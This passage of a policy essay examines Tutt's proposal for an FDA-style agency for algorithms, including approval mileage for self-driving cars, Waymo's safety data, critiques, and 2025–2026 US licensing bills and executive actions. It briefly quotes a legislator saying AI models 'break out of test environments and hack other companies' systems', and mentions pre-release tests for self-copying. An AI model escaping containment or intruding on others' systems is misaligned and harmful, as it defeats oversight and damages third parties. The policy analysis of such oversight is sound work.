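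The agency could also approve a product with conditions. In Tutt's example, it approves a cruise-control algorithm only for highways. Selling an unapproved algorithm would be illegal, and so could off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the agency had not approved. A ban on off-label use would be stricter than the rule for medicines, since American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. It might also be easier to enforce, because a carmaker can program a car to allow cruise control only on highways, whereas a drugmaker can't build a similar limit into a pill. Tutt does not say whether the manufacturer or the driver would be punished if the control failed.

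### How far a car must drive to pass

Tutt's driving standard is precise enough to work out what approval would require. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and one crash does not make another more likely. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a fatal crash is then e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the car needs a record so good that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of matching it. For a car with no fatal crashes, this means:

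*m* = ln(20) / (1.13 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 265 million miles

Every fatal crash raises the required distance, even if the car didn't cause it, because Tutt's standard counts any accident the car is involved in. The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. The last column of the table gives the chance that a car with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes would pass if the agency fixed the distance in advance.

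| Fatal crashes allowed | Miles required | Chance that a car twice as safe as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 million | 22% |
| 1 | 420 million | 31% |
| 2 | 557 million | 39% |

So a car that would halve the number of fatal crashes would probably fail all three versions. A longer trial would be fairer, but the driving distance required soon reaches billions of miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the American research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation with a slightly lower limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they met this limit. They estimated that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

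Waymo's taxis passed 265 million miles without a human driver in the spring of 2026, nine years after Tutt's article appeared. Their total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports required by federal rules and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

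Even this record may not satisfy Tutt's standard. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The fleet would only just pass if none of its roughly three serious crashes was fatal, and would need to reach 420 million miles to pass if one was. The total mileage also covers many versions of the software, and a strict regulator might want evidence about the version on sale.

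Waymo covered this distance largely by carrying passengers in a service that Tutt's rule would have kept off the market until the car had passed its trial. In the second quarter of 2026 the fleet drove about 51 million miles. At that pace a trial of 265 million miles would take about 16 months, but only a company that already runs a large taxi business can drive that far that quickly. Testing with a human ready to take over would be safer, but the human would prevent some of the crashes that the agency would want to count.

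### Evidence an agency could get before sale

An agency could measure crashes that cause serious injury or death, which are more common than fatal crashes alone. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles. By the same formula, a car would need only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was safer than human drivers. A car with Waymo's record would have roughly an 85% chance of driving that far without one. The agency could let a company run a small fleet under supervision until it had enough evidence, much as drug regulators allow trials on a limited number of people before a drug goes on sale.

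This shortcut is weak because it assumes that a car that causes few serious injuries will also cause few deaths. That is plausible for most crashes, but a fault that appeared only in rare conditions might kill people without first causing many lesser injuries. The agency would have to keep counting injuries and deaths after approving a car and be ready to withdraw the approval.

It would also need a limit based on human driving in the areas where the cars operate. Tutt's limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles comes from national figures, which include long stretches of motorway. Waymo reports 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, so its cars would fail if those crashes hurt more than about 1.2 people each on average. But Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles, after an adjustment for crashes that nobody reports to the police.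 Tutt's standard could therefore ban a taxi that was much safer than the drivers it replaced.

Simulation can supply evidence more cheaply. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human errors, but much weaker evidence about new errors of its own, the kind Tutt worries about, because a collection of human crashes will contain few of them.

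Waymo already reviews each new version before release. It prepares a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company decides whether that argument is good enough, and later checks its judgement against the crash record. Tutt's agency could demand the safety case and challenge it, which would require skilled engineers but not 265 million miles of driving.

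The FDA's 2026 paper similarly combines several kinds of evidence. The agency is considering a test of competence modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through standard tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on past patients' records, ask clinicians to judge its answers, or try "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output. Riskier devices would need more evidence, possibly including a full clinical study.

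Shadow deployment suits software that gives a single answer, such as a diagnosis, because doctors can compare the answer with what later happened to the patient. It is less informative for driving software, because if the software would have braked and the human driver did not, nobody can observe how other drivers would have responded to the braking.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The driving figures support this approach, since no affordable trial can establish a very low death rate in advance. But Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, notes that FDA guidance already allows something similar when questions remain about a device's effectiveness, and that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a company should set the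 pass mark for a device whose answers vary. Tutt did supply pass marks, and they show how important it is to choose an outcome that a company can measure before sale.

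## Objections to the drug model and the licensing plans that followed

Many objections to Tutt's comparison of algorithms to drugs begin with one of two differences. Software can change every week, whereas a drug is a fixed compound. A general-purpose AI model also has no single purpose, whereas a company sells a drug for a stated one. The people who proposed AI licensing from 2023 onwards had to address both differences.

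### Products that change and have no single use

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson pointed out in their critique for the R Street Institute that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, and expected many mandatory audits to be obsolete before anyone finished them. Requiring approval before sale could make the problem worse, because every update might count as a new, unapproved product.

Congress partly addressed this objection for medical devices in 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a device's maker submit a plan for future changes and, if the FDA approves the plan, carry them out without a new application. A company that sells software for reading X-rays could say in advance that it will retrain the program on new scans and release the result only if accuracy on a fixed set of cases does not fall. This works when the company can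 describe the change beforehand, so it is less useful for a general-purpose model, which may gain an ability that nobody planned when it is retrained.

A harder problem is that general-purpose AI models have no single use. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits for patients with a particular illness, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. An agency can't make that comparison for a chatbot that writes code, answers medical questions and plans holidays. It could test the chatbot for each common use, but customers would soon find others. Or it could test only whether the model can do a few very dangerous things. Most later licensing plans lean towards the second approach, which is more practical but doesn't require the developer to show that the product is effective, and leaves the regulator with no agreed benefit to weigh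 against the danger.

This objection weakens the later licensing plans more than it weakens Tutt's proposal, because his main examples, such as the self-driving car, each have a use that an agency could specify.

### What approval needs in order to work

Tutt took much of his history of the FDA from Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether the same kind of regulation would suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

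- It is difficult to define the product that the regulator would approve.
- The harms are so uncertain that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them.
- The risks may spread from one place or person to others.
- Many different parties share the work of building, adapting and using a model.

Approval works best when a product has clear boundaries, its harms are measurable and mostly fall on its users, and one company is responsible for it. The self-driving cars Tutt discusses meet most of these conditions, although they can also kill pedestrians, while frontier models meet hardly any of them.

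The uncertainty and the spread of harm matter most, because they undermine the trial. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of detecting it. Suppose instead that one user in ten million would use a model to make a biological weapon. A trial with 3,000 ordinary users would have about a 0.03% chance of including such a person, and most of the victims would never have used the model. Testers can avoid this problem by trying to misuse the model themselves, but if they fail, they have shown only that they could not do it in the time they had.

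Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought that experience with other AI rules and better testing methods could overcome some of the difficulties. Tutt proposed nearly the reverse order, creating the agency early so that it could help develop the standards. Waiting avoids a regulator that can refuse a product but has no reliable grounds for doing so, while starting early keeps the drug model's incentive for companies to pay for good tests.

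In *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that an "FDA for algorithms" would be of limited use, as would a federal robotics commission like Calo's, because AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual methods of administrative law and private firms hold most of the expertise and resources. She suggested giving the public more say over the data that developers use.

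The best reply is that the FDA does not need to know more about a drug than its manufacturer does, because it makes the manufacturer produce the evidence. The AI Now Institute sees the same promise in an FDA-style regime for AI, but warns of "check-box certification" that could distract from the enforcement powers agencies already have. Requiring companies to produce the evidence reduces the expertise an agency needs, but officials who cannot tell a good study from a bad one will still end up ticking boxes.

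### Danger before anything goes on sale

A developer can do damage before it applies to sell anything by using a model inside the company, losing control of it during a test, or letting someone steal it. In November 2026 Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

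The drug model has a checkpoint before market approval, though Tutt gave it little attention. Before a company tries a new drug on people, it must send its plans to the FDA and usually wait 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be requiring permission to train a model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed scheme of this kind, although it borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would work as follows:

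1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release and the company plans experiments to meet each one.
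3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of legal use, with instructions for keeping it safe after release.

For a model with many uses, the scheme is more practical than a drug trial because it breaks "safe" into separate requirements, but it depends on skills that nobody yet has. *Certified Safe* lists challenges including writing a complete set of requirements, designing experiments that reliably demonstrate them, and stopping companies from quietly using an unapproved model themselves. Nobody has a theory that connects a model's test results to what it will do in the world, comparable to the methods aircraft engineers can often use to calculate how a cracked part will affect a wing.

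As evidence for the method, *Certified Safe* notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This count leaves out accidents abroad, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. Flight-control software contributed to both crashes. The FAA had certified the plane, and Boeing's own employees had done part of that work on the agency's behalf. Aviation is still remarkably safe, but certification failed to catch the problem in the case most like the one Tutt worries about.

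### Delay and free speech

Any approval process keeps some good products from people who would benefit from them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case about AI in *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*. The institute prefers industry standards that practitioners develop through experience, and expects licensing to delay products and protect established companies from new rivals.

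A deadline can limit the delay. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and the 1962 law extended this to 180 days. Tutt set no deadline, which left his plan more exposed to the objection than necessary. But with a short deadline, officials may have to reject a product or let it through before they have had time to understand it.

Requiring approval could also give the government power over what a program tells people. Thierer and Chilson argue that if "code is speech", algorithms are speech too. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, fears that if developers need approval to earn revenue, the government could demand concessions, starting with reasonable safety conditions and ending with limits on speech.

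Tutt's answer in *Software Speech* is that courts should ask what it means to society to treat a category of program as speech. That works easily for software that steers a car, but language models are harder because people use them both as tools and as sources of information and opinion. A rule about whether a model can help someone build a weapon would be easier to defend than a rule about its political views. But an official with wide discretion could refuse to approve a model because of its politics and give safety as the reason, so the law would need a published test and a quick way to appeal in court.

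### Licences for the largest models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to the Senate on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. According to the transcript quoted by the AI Now Institute, his first recommendation was an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself.

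Later in 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a government licence to release a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". They compared the licence with permits for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported advance approval of certain AI systems.

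These plans kept Tutt's central rule but used scale, measured by computation, to decide when it applies. By 2023 nearly all AI products had learned their own rules, so opacity, one of his criteria, no longer distinguished them, but scale did. *Certified Safe* points out that only a few companies can afford the huge investments needed to reach dangerous capabilities, so the regulator would have few models to examine. Computation becomes a less reliable measure as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same abilities with less of it.

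Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley combined the two approaches in a framework they published in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The companies would have to test their models before release and report incidents afterwards.

Later bills assigned oversight to existing departments. The U.S. Senate's 2024 *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed giving the role to the Energy Department. Their bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have barred developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in federal testing.

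States mostly chose a milder rule than licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in laws such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Tutt would have classed this requirement as disclosure.

### The checks that already exist

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also work with the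 government to choose those partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". On paper, the government has a test and a period of early access, but no power to refuse clearance. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" while building the benchmark such an agency would need.

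The events that followed looked more like licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes them. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

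A company that has just seen a rival's models withdrawn has good reason to wait for permission, even though a government request is weaker than a legal requirement. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to impose a permit system lawfully. A company that complies with requests may never bring the lawsuit that would test this argument.

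According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by 13 October, so it is unclear which models it covers. This secrecy is a serious defect by Tutt's standards as well as the critics'. Under his performance standards, a company would at least have known what it had to achieve, and the public could have debated whether the limit was right.

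The administration has a separate agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement does not require approval before release.

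### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier models, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Tutt's plan because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced it in a press release on 3 December, promising oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development.

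The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs and two colleagues, would start oversight earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, a power that Tutt did not propose. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

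Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version applied to any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

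The bill's idea of harm was also much narrower than Tutt's. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involved death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deaths caused by a surgical robot in separate incidents, one patient at a time, would not qualify, regardless of the total.

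The next table compares Tutt's plan with MONITOR.

| | Tutt's plan | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An algorithm's opacity, complexity and danger | How advanced a model is |
| Test | Safe and effective for its intended use, with measures against misuse | Evaluation by independent verification organisations |
| Timing | Before sale for a covered use | Before release |
| Regulator | A new independent agency | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
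| State law | Federal rules would probably override it | Stronger state laws survive |

Putting a safety regulator inside the Commerce Department repeats the conflict of missions that Bar-Gill and Warren saw in the bank regulators. The department's main mission is to promote American business, so the regulator could face similar pressure when a leading company wanted a quick approval.

The plans have moved furthest from what Tutt expected on preemption of state law. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state law in three areas. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised it as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". In September, Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Yet none of the three December proposals would displace stronger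 state laws. Developers would therefore face federal requirements without the single national standard that Tutt thought would make them worthwhile.

### Did Tutt influence these plans?

Tutt anticipated the main feature of MONITOR by nine years, but this does not show that anyone in Congress took it from him. Calo and Scherer had proposed federal bodies for robots and AI before he did. The AI Now Institute lists him first among people who have discussed an "FDA for AI" and dates such proposals from 2017, the year his article appeared. This is good evidence that researchers know the article, but not that it influenced the drafting of any bill.

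Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, instead credits four years of learning from "experts, companies and researchers", many of them in California. One of them could have read Tutt, but they could as easily have thought of the FDA themselves, as Posner and Weyl did. A citation in a committee report, or a statement from someone who helped write one of the bills, would be much better evidence of Tutt's influence than the resemblance between the plans.
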